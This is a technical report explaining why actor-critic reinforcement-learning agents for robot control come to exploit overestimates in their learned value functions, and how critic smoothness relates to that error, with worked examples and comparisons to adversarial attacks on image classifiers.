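# Why actor-critic agents exploit errors in their learned value functions, and how to measure the smoothness of those functions

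## What are the actor and the critic, and why must the critic guess?

Actor-critic methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They use two neural networks. The actor picks an action for each situation, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from an action. Training adjusts the actor so that its actions score higher with the critic. Engineers use these methods mostly for continuous control, where an action is a list of real numbers such as motor positions. For example, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes walking controllers for two humanoid robots, trained with these methods in 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

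The critic's estimates contain errors, so an actor trained to raise the critic's score can end up choosing actions that score well only because the critic overestimates them. This report calls that process critic exploitation. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) described the actor as conducting a "quasi adversarial search" for overestimated values, and tested its critics by looking for small changes in action that change the output a lot. Whether such a test detects critic exploitation depends on how the two networks learn from data and from each other.

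### A robot that learns to walk

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes on lawns, bark mulch and a hiking trail, with no training in simulation. The robot's sensors provide a state s 20 times a second: the tilt of the body, its velocities, the angle and speed of every joint, which feet touch the ground, and the previous action. The actor, written π, maps that state to an action a = π(s), a set of 12 target positions, one for each joint. The robot then receives a reward r, which is 1 while the forward speed is between a target speed and twice that speed, and falls off linearly outside that range. A small penalty for turning is subtracted from the total.

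Smith and colleagues first rewarded the robot for forward speed measured along its own body. The robot dived forward, because a robot falling onto its head moves fast in the direction it faces. So they changed the reward to measure speed parallel to the ground.

A single reward is a poor guide to a good action, since a lunge may earn a full point now and cause a fall half a second later. The quantity to maximise is therefore the discounted return,

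r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. With γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away (five seconds, at the A1's pace) counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Seo and colleagues found 0.97 better for plain walking and 0.99 better for imitating a dance. The discount also sets a scale. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and a critic that outputs several thousand on such a task is wrong whatever the robot is doing. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, used this kind of arithmetic to judge whether their critics' outputs were plausible.

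The true value Q^π(s,a) is the average return the robot would get if it took action a in state s and let the actor π choose every action afterwards. Measuring it for one state-action pair would mean putting the robot in that state, executing that action, letting the actor continue, and repeating the trial often enough to average out chance. Training requires this value for a huge variety of pairs, while the actor keeps changing, so a network called the critic, written Q̂(s,a), estimates it instead.

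### How each network learns

The raw material is the transition: a record (s, a, r, s') of a state, the action taken, the reward received and the state that came next. True values obey a simple relation, the Bellman equation, by which the value of a pair equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the pair that follows, on average. The critic's training target copies this relation and puts the critic's own estimate where the unknown true value should stand:

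y = r + γQ̂(s', π(s'))

Each update moves Q̂(s,a) slightly towards y by reducing the squared difference between them. Suppose the reward is 1 and the critic's estimate for the next state and the action the actor would take there is 80. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2, so if Q̂(s,a) is 75, the update raises it.

In that sum, only the 1 came from the environment, and the other 79.2 came from the critic. Training an estimator towards a target that includes its own output is called bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to end, but it also passes errors from one estimate to another. If the true value of the next pair is 60, the target is too high by 19.8, and training moves the critic towards it just as it would towards a correct target.

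The actor needs the action that the critic scores highest. With a handful of possible actions a program could score them all, but joints do not offer a handful. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a seven-jointed arm with only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions. The A1's 12 joints would have 531,441, still with only three positions each. So the actor improves by small steps uphill. Writing φ for its weights, the direction of each step is the average over states of

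∇_a Q̂(s,a), taken at a = π(s), times ∇_φ π(s).

The first factor, the action gradient, shows for each joint whether a slightly larger target angle would raise the critic's score, and how steeply. The second factor converts these slopes into changes to the actor's weights. The update relies only on the critic's slope to determine how the action should change. The robot may try the new action later, but the formula doesn't require it.

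Three standard algorithms use these two updates. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), introduced by Lillicrap and colleagues, is the basic version, with one critic and an actor that outputs a single action per state. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower score in the target, updates the actor less often, and adds a little noise to the target action. SAC (soft actor-critic) also has two critics, but its actor samples actions from a learned distribution and receives a bonus for choosing them less predictably, so π(s) in the formulas stands for a sampled action. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) extended SAC and tested it on real robots. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*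 (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same action gradient drives the actor in TD3 and SAC.

### Old data, slow targets and repeated updates

Robot time is expensive, so these algorithms store transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them by training on random batches. In its original tests, TD3 kept the agent's entire history, up to a million steps, and drew 100 transitions at a time. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a recent descendant of SAC, raised the capacity from the usual one million transitions to ten million.

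Most transitions in a buffer came from earlier versions of the actor. Learning the current policy's value from them is called off-policy learning. It can work because, given the state and action, the reward and next state depend only on the environment, so an old transition remains good evidence about the environment whichever policy produced it. The current policy enters the target only through the action π(s'), which the algorithm recomputes at every update. This action is the only input to the target that the buffer does not supply.

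Since y contains Q̂, every update to the critic would also shift the target it is trained to match. Lillicrap and colleagues found that this often made training unstable, so they computed y with a target network, a second copy of the critic whose weights θ' trail the critic's weights θ by the rule θ' ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ'. In TD3, τ is 0.005, so each step closes half a percent of the gap between the two sets of weights. DDPG and TD3 also keep a slow copy of the actor. The critic's slow copy steadies the target but adds no new information about the world, and it reproduces the critic's errors after a delay.

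The other device is the update ratio, the number of gradient updates per environment step, often written UTD for "update-to-data". Standard SAC has a ratio of 1. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) raised it to 20, and Smith and colleagues also made 20 critic updates in the twentieth of a second between two of the A1's actions. Kim and colleagues had plenty of data from 1,024 simulated robots running in parallel, and made only 2 updates per 1,024 new transitions, a ratio about ten thousand times lower than 20. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from scarce data, but the agent also bootstraps more times on the same transitions before it collects new ones. Kim and colleagues list compounding errors as one drawback of frequent updates.

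### The pair that is missing from the buffer

A buffer can hold plenty of data from both the old policy and the new one and still lack what the critic needs. Voelcker and colleagues give a small example, restated here for a walking robot that has run both policies many times. Under the old policy, the robot takes a short step from a standing start, s₀, lands in a crouch, s₁, and shuffles. Under the new policy, it takes a long step from s₀, arrives in mid-stride, s₂, and pushes off hard.

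| State | Old policy's action | New policy's action |
|---|---|---|
| s₀, standing | short step: in the buffer | long step: in the buffer |
| s₁, crouching | shuffle: in the buffer | push off: never tried |
| s₂, mid-stride | never there | push off: in the buffer |

The new policy is a function of the state, so it outputs an action for the crouch, s₁, even though it never reaches that state. That action is to push off. Suppose a training batch includes the old transition from s₀ to s₁ by a short step. Its target is r + γQ̂(s₁, push off). The robot has never pushed off from a crouch, so no transition in the buffer records what happens when it does. The critic still gives that pair a score, because a neural network returns a number for any input, and the score goes into the target for (s₀, short step), a pair the robot did experience.

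The critic must guess the score of (s₁, push off) because the loss compares the critic with its target only at stored pairs, and this pair is not stored. Training changes that pair's score only as a side effect of fitting other pairs. The critic can therefore match its targets on every transition in the buffer and still be badly wrong about the crouch, which in turn makes it wrong about the short step.

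The accuracy of the critic's guess depends on how close the state and action are to those in the buffer. With 12 real-valued joint targets, the actor's choice almost never matches a stored action, so nearly every training target rests on an untried pair. Where the buffer holds similar actions in similar states, the network interpolates and the guess may be good. Without enough nearby data, the estimate "may be arbitrarily bad", according to *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018), which named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2019) traced the error to actions outside the training data and described how it accumulates as one target feeds into another.

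The usual check for overfitting, which measures the critic's error on transitions set aside from training, would miss this because those transitions come from the same buffer and also contain actions from earlier policies. Voelcker and colleagues had to simulate the current policy's actions from stored states, and they found that the critic's error was larger there than on the transitions set aside.

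Fresh experience can correct a bad guess. If the critic scores an untried action too high, the actor shifts towards it, the robot tries it, and the poor result enters the buffer. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this happens for agents that keep collecting data, whereas agents confined to a fixed dataset never get this correction. In the walking example, even an agent that keeps collecting data may wait a long time for it, because the new policy no longer passes through the crouch. The robot would return to the crouch only after the inflated score had spread to the short step and made it look better than the long one, and by then the error would already have changed how the robot walks.

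### Critic error, overestimation and smoothness

The critic error at a pair is the difference between estimate and true value:

e(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − Q^π(s,a)

Chen and colleagues call this quantity the bias. They estimated it by running the current policy, adding up the discounted rewards that followed each visited pair, and subtracting the total from the critic's output. The diving robot had a different problem, because a dive did earn a high reward under the first formula and even a perfect critic would have given it a high value. Critic error can arise even when the reward is exactly what the designers want, if the critic forecasts that reward wrongly. The true value also depends on the policy, so the error at a pair can change when the actor changes and the critic does not.

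Overestimation means a positive critic error at the actions the policy chooses. A score that is far too high for an action the actor never selects does not count, and it does no harm while it stays unselected. Nor does every overestimate mislead the actor. If the critic were 20 points too high for every action alike, the ranking of the actions would be unchanged, and so would the slope, since

∇_a Q̂(s,a) = ∇_a Q^π(s,a) + ∇_a e(s,a)

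and the last term vanishes for a constant error. Chen and colleagues accordingly treat the unevenness of the error as no less important than its average. Why the errors at chosen actions tend to come out positive in the first place needs an argument of its own.

Critic smoothness is how little Q̂(s,a) changes when the action changes slightly. Anyone who has the network can compute it without moving the robot, whereas measuring the critic's error takes many runs of the policy. Smoothness is still an unreliable substitute for error, because its definition does not involve the true value. A critic that outputs 90 for every action in every state is perfectly smooth, but it may be wrong everywhere. In robotics, "smoothness" can also mean the steadiness of the executed movements. Lee and colleagues study action jitter, the rapid oscillation of actions over time, and argue that the shape of the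 critic causes it.

Both updates take states from the buffer and evaluate the critic at the actions the actor chooses for them, π(s') in the target and π(s) in the action gradient. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, notes more generally that a function fitted to one distribution of inputs is then used on another, partly because the new policy visits different states and partly because maximising the return itself shifts the distribution. Each actor update moves the chosen actions toward higher critic values, whether or not any stored transition lies nearby.

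## Why does improving a policy against an imperfect critic produce overestimates?

### The largest of several noisy scores

The effect is easiest to see with a handful of actions and no actor network. Q-learning, an older relative of the actor-critic algorithms, scores every action available in the next state and puts the highest score into the target:

y = r + γ max Q̂(s', a')

*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) showed that this maximum can be too high on average even when none of the individual scores is.

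Take ten actions that are equally good, each with a true value of 50. The critic scores each one with an independent error from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every score is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 51.54, because the maximum picks out whichever action happened to get the most flattering error. With two actions the average excess is 0.56. In symbols,

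E[max Q̂] ≥ max E[Q̂],

which Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, derive in one line from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions. The usual name for the excess is maximisation bias.

For a given number of actions, the overestimate is largest when all of them are equally good. Thrun and Schwartz found that, with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the average overestimate for n equally good actions is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), or 0.82ε for ten. If the best action is better than the second best by more than the errors can reverse, the maximum always picks the right action and the bias disappears. They expected the bias to be near its worst in robot navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal merit, and near zero in game playing, where few moves are good. Continuous control is more like navigation, because a slightly different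 joint angle usually has almost the same value.

The errors need not be random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proved that if m equally good actions have errors that sum to zero and a mean squared error of C, the highest score is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, reached when nine scores are 1/3 too high and one is 3 too low. The paper also fitted polynomials to exact true values at a few sampled states, omitting different states for each of ten actions. Although the samples had no noise, the highest estimate was above the true value at almost every state. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sample, overestimated more than a stiffer one because it was less accurate between the samples. Much the same problem arises when a neural critic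 evaluates actions missing from the replay buffer.

A bias of 1.54 may sound harmless on a scale that runs to 100. But the target passes on the bias already present in the next state's scores, and the maximum adds to it. If every backup adds a fresh bias b, the total bias B satisfies

B = γ(B + b), so B = γb/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the sum is 99b, or about 152 for the ten actions, which exceeds the largest possible return when no reward is above 1. This calculation assumes equally good actions and fresh errors at every backup, so it illustrates how much bootstrapping can amplify errors but does not predict a given agent's behavior.

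Thrun and Schwartz found similar overestimation in a simulated robot with five possible movements, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for collisions. With one type of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be above 1. Even their best approximator failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. Errors must be small on a long path because the value has to rise with every step towards the goal, and neighbouring steps differ very little in value. They calculated that a 60-step path with five actions requires errors below about 0.0094, whatever the discount factor.

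### Choosing an action and valuing it with the same score

The maximum in the target both selects an action and supplies that action's value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) writes selection and evaluation as separate functions and traces the bias to using one estimate for both. When an overestimate helps an action get selected, the target then includes that same overestimate.

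*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) isolates this double use in a small simulation. The true value of an action a between −1 and 1 is 1 − a², so the best action is 0. At each of 120 steps, the program draws 64 random actions and scores them with a "selector" critic that has a bump of overestimation, 0.45 high, centred on a = 0.55. A second critic, the "evaluator", has a bump 0.12 high, centred on −0.55. Every score also includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The selector's bump raises its score at 0.55 to about 1.15, above the best action's true value of 1, so the selected action is usually near 0.55.

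One variant values the selected action with the selector's own score. Another keeps the same action and values it with the evaluator. The simulation then accumulates the error of the value as bootstrapping would:

B_t = 0.98 B_{t−1} + (estimated value − true value)

Over 300 runs, the first variant built up a persistent positive bias, while the second variant's bias stayed near zero. An excess of about 0.45 per step would add up to roughly 20 by the end under this rule. Both variants selected the same actions, so the difference came entirely from where each took its value.

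But the second variant still chose bad actions. An accurate value for a = 0.55 does not move the selection towards 0, and Zou and colleagues had to change how the actions were ranked to improve the choice. The evaluator also did well partly because the example puts its bump on the opposite side from the selector's. With a shared bump, both variants would have overestimated. Critics in a real agent learn from the same replay buffer and often from each other's targets, so some of their errors are likely to coincide.

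### An actor that takes small steps

The target in DDPG, TD3 and SAC uses the critic's score at the action the actor proposes, rather than the maximum score over all actions. Training has moved the actor only some way toward higher-scoring actions, so it isn't obvious that the overestimation bias remains. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested the effect of adding zero-mean noise to the scores in the target. A target that took the maximum converged to values above the optimal ones. The comparison target averaged over the policy's actions, where noise unrelated to the policy has no systematic effect.

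In an actor-critic agent, however, the errors and the policy are related, because the actor learned from the same critic. How strongly depends on how far the actor has followed the critic's scores. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, represents this with a number α̃, which is large when the actor has hardly responded to the scores and small when it has exploited them thoroughly. If the critic's errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the overestimation added by one update is at most

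(γ/2α̃) × the largest error variance among the next state's actions,

averaged over next states. With a variance of 1 everywhere and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.1 for α̃ = 5 and about 1 for α̃ = 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples it. This is only a ceiling, and α̃ is a device of the theory that nobody sets directly, although Özalp notes that a higher learning rate for the actor corresponds to a lower α̃.

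Fujimoto and colleagues, in the paper that introduced TD3, gave an argument for the gradient update itself. Imagine two updates from the same policy π. One follows the critic's gradient and leads to a policy π_approx. The other follows the gradient of the true value, which no algorithm has access to, and leads to π_true. Both steps have the same small length. Leaving out the averages over states, the argument runs:

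1. Q̂(s, π_approx(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, π_true(s)), because no other short step of that length raises the critic's score faster than a step along the critic's own gradient.
2. Q^π(s, π_true(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, π_approx(s)), for the same reason applied to the true value.
3. Q̂(s, π_true(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, π_true(s)), by assumption: on average the critic does not underestimate the policy that the true gradient would have produced.

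Chained together, these give

Q̂(s, π_approx(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, π_true(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, π_true(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, π_approx(s)),

so at the actions of the updated policy the critic's average score is at least as high as the true value.

The conclusion depends on the third line, and both fail if the critic is 5 points too low everywhere. A weaker but still useful result holds without that line. Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that the critic error at π_approx is at least as large as the error at π_true, whether or not either error is positive. Following the critic therefore leads to actions whose estimated values are at least as high, relative to their true values, as those of the actions that real improvement would have reached.

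The "true value" here, Q^π, is the return from taking the new action once and then following the old policy. If the update improved the policy, the new policy's own return may be higher than Q^π, so the inequality alone does not prove that the critic overestimates that return.

The equal step lengths matter because a real actor's step grows with the critic's slope. Suppose the critic's slope has the right direction but half the true steepness. The critic's step is then half as long as the step from the true value function, so the true step raises the critic's score more, and the first inequality fails. Fujimoto and colleagues handle steps that aren't set to equal length by making a stronger assumption, that the critic is exactly right on average along the direction of true improvement.

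A short calculation shows where the overestimate comes from in that case. Let the actor adjust the action directly, and write g for the slope of the true value and h for the slope of the critic error, both with respect to the action. The action gradient is g + h. After a small step of η(g + h), the critic's score has risen by η|g + h|² and the true value by ηg·(g + h). The difference is the growth in the error:

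η(g·h + |h|²)

If the error's slope is unrelated to the true slope, the first term averages to zero and the second is always positive. With a true slope of 1 along one joint and a spurious slope of 1 along another, the critic's score rises by 2η and the true value by η. So the error at the chosen action grows on average, even if the algorithm never takes a maximum over actions and the critic was exactly right where the step began. The error shrinks only when it slopes against the true value and is less steep, as with the critic that is half as steep as the true value.

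### Two critics with errors of the same size

The calculation contains the slope of the error but not its size. A one-dimensional example shows what difference this makes. There is one state, the action a lies between −1 and 1, and its true value is −a², so the best action is 0. The critic is

Q̂(a) = −a² + 0.1 sin(ωa).

Its error never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, and ω sets how quickly the error varies with the action.

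| | ω = 2 | ω = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square over all actions) | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| Steepest slope of the error | 0.2 | 2 |
| Critic's best action | 0.098 | 0.075 |
| Overestimate at that action | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| True value at that action | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| Where gradient ascent from a = 0.8 stops | 0.098 | 0.67 |
| True value where it stops | −0.010 | −0.45 |
| Overestimate where it stops | 0.02 | 0.07 |

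The second critic's typical error is slightly smaller, but the overestimate at its best action is five times larger, close to the most the error allows. With ω = 20, the error goes through more than six full cycles between −1 and 1, so it has a crest close to the true optimum, and the critic's best action is almost exactly at that crest. With ω = 2, the error completes less than one cycle, and moving to its crest at a = 0.79 would reduce the true value by far more than the error adds. Faster variation acts like having more actions to choose from, because the error takes many nearly independent values within a small range of actions instead of only a few.

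A program that could score every action would choose a nearly optimal one with either critic, and a slightly better one with the second. An actor that climbs the gradient does much worse with the second critic. It stops where the true slope, −2a, and the slope of the error, 0.1ω cos(ωa), cancel. For ω = 2, the error's slope is never more than 0.2, so the two can cancel only within 0.1 of the optimum, and ascent from a = 0.8 reaches a = 0.098. For ω = 20, the error's slope reaches 2, which is enough to cancel the true slope anywhere in the range. The critic then has seven peaks, and ascent from a = 0.8 stops at the first, a = 0.67, where the true value is −0.45.

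The overestimate at 0.67 is 0.07, which is smaller than at the critic's best action, but the loss in true value is about 80 times greater. The size of an overestimate is therefore a poor guide to how much true value is lost. The small-step condition from the TD3 argument also matters here. With ω = 20, a single step of 0.24 from a = 0 passes the peak at 0.075 and lands in a trough, where the critic underestimates by 0.1.

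Critic training does little to rule out the second kind of error, because the squared difference between score and target depends on values and not directly on slopes. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, trained a DDPG critic on a task with one state and a reward of 1 only for actions in a narrow band around 0.5. The learned scores and their gradients varied irregularly across the action range. The task is hard for any gradient method, since the reward is flat except at the two edges of the band and even a perfect critic would give the actor no slope to follow. Any slope the actor finds away from those edges comes from the critic's errors or from its smoothing of the jump.

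D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, put the point as a bound. For a deterministic actor whose output changes at a limited rate L when its weights change,

|true policy gradient − estimated policy gradient| ≤ L/(1 − γ) × the average of |∇_a e(s,a)| at a = π(s).

The right side of the bound contains the slope error but not the size of the critic's error. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the slope error by 100. Such a bound guarantees a good gradient when the slope error is small, but a large slope error may be harmless.

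D'Oro and Jaśkowski tested the idea with an algorithm called MAGE, which trains the critic to match both the value and the slope of its target, using a learned model of the environment to compute that slope. The most telling baseline was an otherwise identical agent with an ordinary value-matching loss. Over the first 100,000 steps of simulated control tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as that agent and the other baselines on every task. When the critic was trained to match slopes alone, training tended to settle on degenerate solutions, so they had to keep a term for the ordinary value error. Although the actor relies on the critic's slope, the bootstrapped target still depends on the critic's value.

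### How the error returns through the target

The explanation so far assumes a fixed critic. In training, the critic's next target uses its score at the actor's new action, so the overestimate that the actor has just found becomes part of what the critic learns. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a flawed critic rates a poor action highly, the actor shifts towards that action, and the next updates reinforce it.

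The walking robot's actor is also updated towards actions the critic scores higher at the crouch, s₁, whenever a training batch includes that state, even though the current policy never visits it. If the critic overrates one push-off there by 20 points, the actor moves towards that push-off, and the target for the short step that led into the crouch rises by up to 19.8. The critic's score for the short step then rises, which raises the targets for the state-action pairs that lead to it. These updates all follow the algorithm as prescribed and require no new experience.

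Small errors also contribute to overestimation. A critic never fits its targets perfectly, and Fujimoto and colleagues showed that these errors accumulate along the path the policy takes. If the critic's estimate is 0.1 above its target at every state-action pair, it will be 0.1/(1 − γ) = 10 above the true value when γ = 0.99. Errors of mixed sign would largely cancel, but the actor reduces this cancellation by favouring actions that have positive errors or lead to states that do.

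Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that because the errors differ between states and actions, bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better than others. They distinguish this from deliberate optimism, where an algorithm adds a bonus to actions with uncertain values so that the agent tries them. Maximisation bias appears only after the update, in values that appear certain.

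Underestimates propagate less than overestimates. Two push-offs from the crouch might each have a true value of 60, while the critic scores one at 80 and the other at 40. The errors average zero, but the actor chooses the first push-off, so the 80 enters the target. The 40 enters no target and therefore doesn't affect the value estimates for earlier states. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes the same asymmetry for greedy selection among discrete actions. Fujimoto and colleagues relied on it when they designed TD3 to use the lower of two critics' scores, accepting some underestimation as the less harmful error.

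The asymmetry has limits, because a gradient-trained actor leaves an underestimated action only if the critic's slope leads away from it. If the critic underestimates all the nearby actions by the same amount, the error doesn't change the slope, so it doesn't move the actor, and the low value goes into the target like any other. Underestimates can also last longer than overestimates. Once the agent tries an overrated action, the new experience corrects its score. But the actor steers away from an underrated action, which may be the best one available, and unless exploration reaches that action, the buffer never receives the transition that would correct its score.

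## In what sense is the actor's search adversarial?

The word "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. Programs that find such changes follow the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input. An actor finds higher-scoring actions in the same way.

### How to fool an image classifier

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel brightnesses, and outputs a probability for each possible label. Its loss L(x, y) is large when it gives the correct label y a low probability. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap version, the fast gradient sign method:

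x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The method moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A single step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a much larger ε of 0.25, the method made one network mislabel 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

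Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples as the sum of many small effects. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average size of m. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. A digit image has 784 pixels, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.25 the score rises by 19.6. If all the weights were that size, random signs would typically change the score by only about 0.7, because most of the effects cancel. An action has far fewer inputs. For a walking robot with 12 joint targets, the matched step is about 3.5 times as effective as a random one, compared with 28 times for the digits. To gain as much, an actor therefore needs a steep critic or the freedom to change the action by a larger amount.

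Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem: find the highest loss among all images in a permitted set around x. They used projected gradient steps, which repeat a small version of the step above and return the image to the permitted set whenever it leaves:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

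The projection Π replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside it. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the projection clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.1 and a step size of α = 0.04, a pixel whose gradient stays positive is 0.04 from its original value after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.1 after three, because the third step would otherwise take it to 0.12. The method recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can change direction where the loss curves.

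For each of five images, Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points. The searches ended at many widely separated peaks, but the losses there were nearly equal. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks, though isolated higher peaks might exist. Voelcker and colleagues later applied the same steps to a critic's action input to estimate the critic's smoothness.

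### What "quasi" means

If the actor could adjust an action directly, its update would be

a ← a + η∇ₐQ̂(s, a)

where η is the step size. The table sets this beside the image attack.

| | Attack on a classifier | Actor's update |
|---|---|---|
| Output that rises | loss at the correct label | critic's score |
| Input that moves | the pixels of one image | the action, through weights that all states share |
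| Limit on the search | within ε of the original image | the range of possible actions |
| Network under search | usually fixed | changes throughout training |

Voelcker and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call the search "quasi adversarial" because nothing requires the actor to find an action close to one in the replay buffer.

For images, the limit on a perturbation hides the change and also keeps it too small to alter what the picture shows. The correct label stays the same, so a new answer from the network must be a mistake. The actor has no such guarantee, because its purpose is to find improvements, and a distant action with a higher score may be a mistake or a real improvement.

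Hussing and colleagues collected 1,000 random transitions and then trained a SAC agent for tens of thousands of updates without new data, which made the critic's values diverge. Penalising the distance between the actor's action and the stored one, which comes close to limiting the actor's search, greatly reduced the divergence but did not stop it. The actor's freedom to leave the data therefore accounts for much of the divergence in this deliberately extreme setting. They suspect that the optimiser's momentum, which carries past updates into later ones, amplifies it.

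### When does climbing the critic find errors?

An attack on a classifier climbs the loss, which measures error directly. The actor climbs the critic's score, whose slope is the true slope g plus the error's slope h. By the earlier calculation, a small step raises

the true value by η(|g|² + g·h), and the error by η(|h|² + g·h).

The term g·h appears in both the change in true value and the change in error, so the error grows more than the true value exactly when |h| is larger than |g|, whatever the angle between the two slopes. If g is 3 along one joint and h is 1 along another, nine tenths of the rise in the critic's score is real and one tenth is error. Swapping the two sizes reverses these shares.

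Near the best action, g shrinks to zero, so even a slight error slope exceeds it. Suppose the true value falls by ½cd² at a distance d from the best action. Its slope there is cd, so an error of slope k is steeper within a distance k/c of the best action. The loss of true value inside that region is at most k²/(2c). With c = 2 and k = 0.2, the region extends 0.1 from the best action and the loss is at most 0.01. With k = 2, it extends 1 and the loss can reach 1, which is why the rapidly varying sine error did so much more damage than the slow one. An actor that has almost solved its task may be following mostly the error's slope, but it loses little true value if that slope is gentle.

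Far from the stored actions, where the critic extrapolates, h itself can be large. Voelcker and colleagues found that value estimates diverged mainly at the start of training, when the buffer covers few of the current policy's actions. Hussing and colleagues, who made 32 updates per environment step, saw divergence at arbitrary times. They suspect that divergence depends on how much of the state-action space the data covers, rather than on the amount of experience.

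The search also explains why Voelcker and colleagues expected a learned model of the environment to generalise better than the critic. Every update moves the actor towards actions that the critic overrates, whereas no comparable search targets the model's errors. Those errors can still reach the actor through a critic trained on the model's predictions. Voelcker and colleagues list the exploitation of model errors among the known risks of learned models, and they took only 5 percent of each training batch from the model.

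### One actor, many states and a moving critic

An attacker can compute a separate perturbation for every image, whereas an actor uses one network for all states and updates it with a gradient averaged over a batch. Suppose a change in one weight would raise the same joint target equally in two states. If the critic's error has a slope of +1 with respect to that target in one state and −1 in the other, the two contributions cancel and the error doesn't move the weight. If the slope is +1 in both, the error moves the weight. So errors that recur across many states steer the actor more than isolated ones do. Averaging protects only weakly against isolated errors, because a flexible network can learn to respond differently in different states.

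An image attack usually takes between one and a few dozen steps. The actor keeps searching throughout training, while the critic also changes. The outcome depends on how often each network updates, and *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026), a large empirical comparison of design choices, treats the two update ratios separately. Extra critic updates can give a more accurate estimate before the actor updates. Extra actor updates tend to make the policy greedier, bringing it closer to the action that maximises the critic's current score. Classical theory assumes that the critic updates faster than the actor. With a neural critic, though, extra updates also add bootstrapping, so they do not guarantee better estimates at the actions the actor chooses.

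### Acting on a mistake

Classifiers can learn to resist attacks if their training includes correctly labelled adversarial examples. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on images of digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The altered images needed no new labelling, because each kept the label of its original. An agent can't copy the value of an untried action from similar actions in this way, so it has to try the action to learn its value.

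In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call the resulting repair corrective feedback. It works well in single-step tasks, where the reward alone is the training target. In longer tasks, repeating the action doesn't correct the error if the critic's estimate at the next state is wrong.

They illustrate this with a small tree of seven states, in which the agent chooses left or right at each branch and receives a reward only at the end. Every episode passes through the root, but each end state is reached much less often. The critic is therefore slow to correct errors at the end states, and those errors enter the targets for the states the agent visits most. Because the critic gives similar states similar values, updates toward these wrong targets can also make correct estimates wrong. In a simulated task of this general kind, with a neural network as critic, errors at the states the policy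 visited most tended to increase for long periods. The learner had access to every possible transition, so missing data was not the cause.

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, lacks even this imperfect correction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* reproduces an experiment in which an offline SAC agent's return first rose and then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so it differs from ordinary overfitting.

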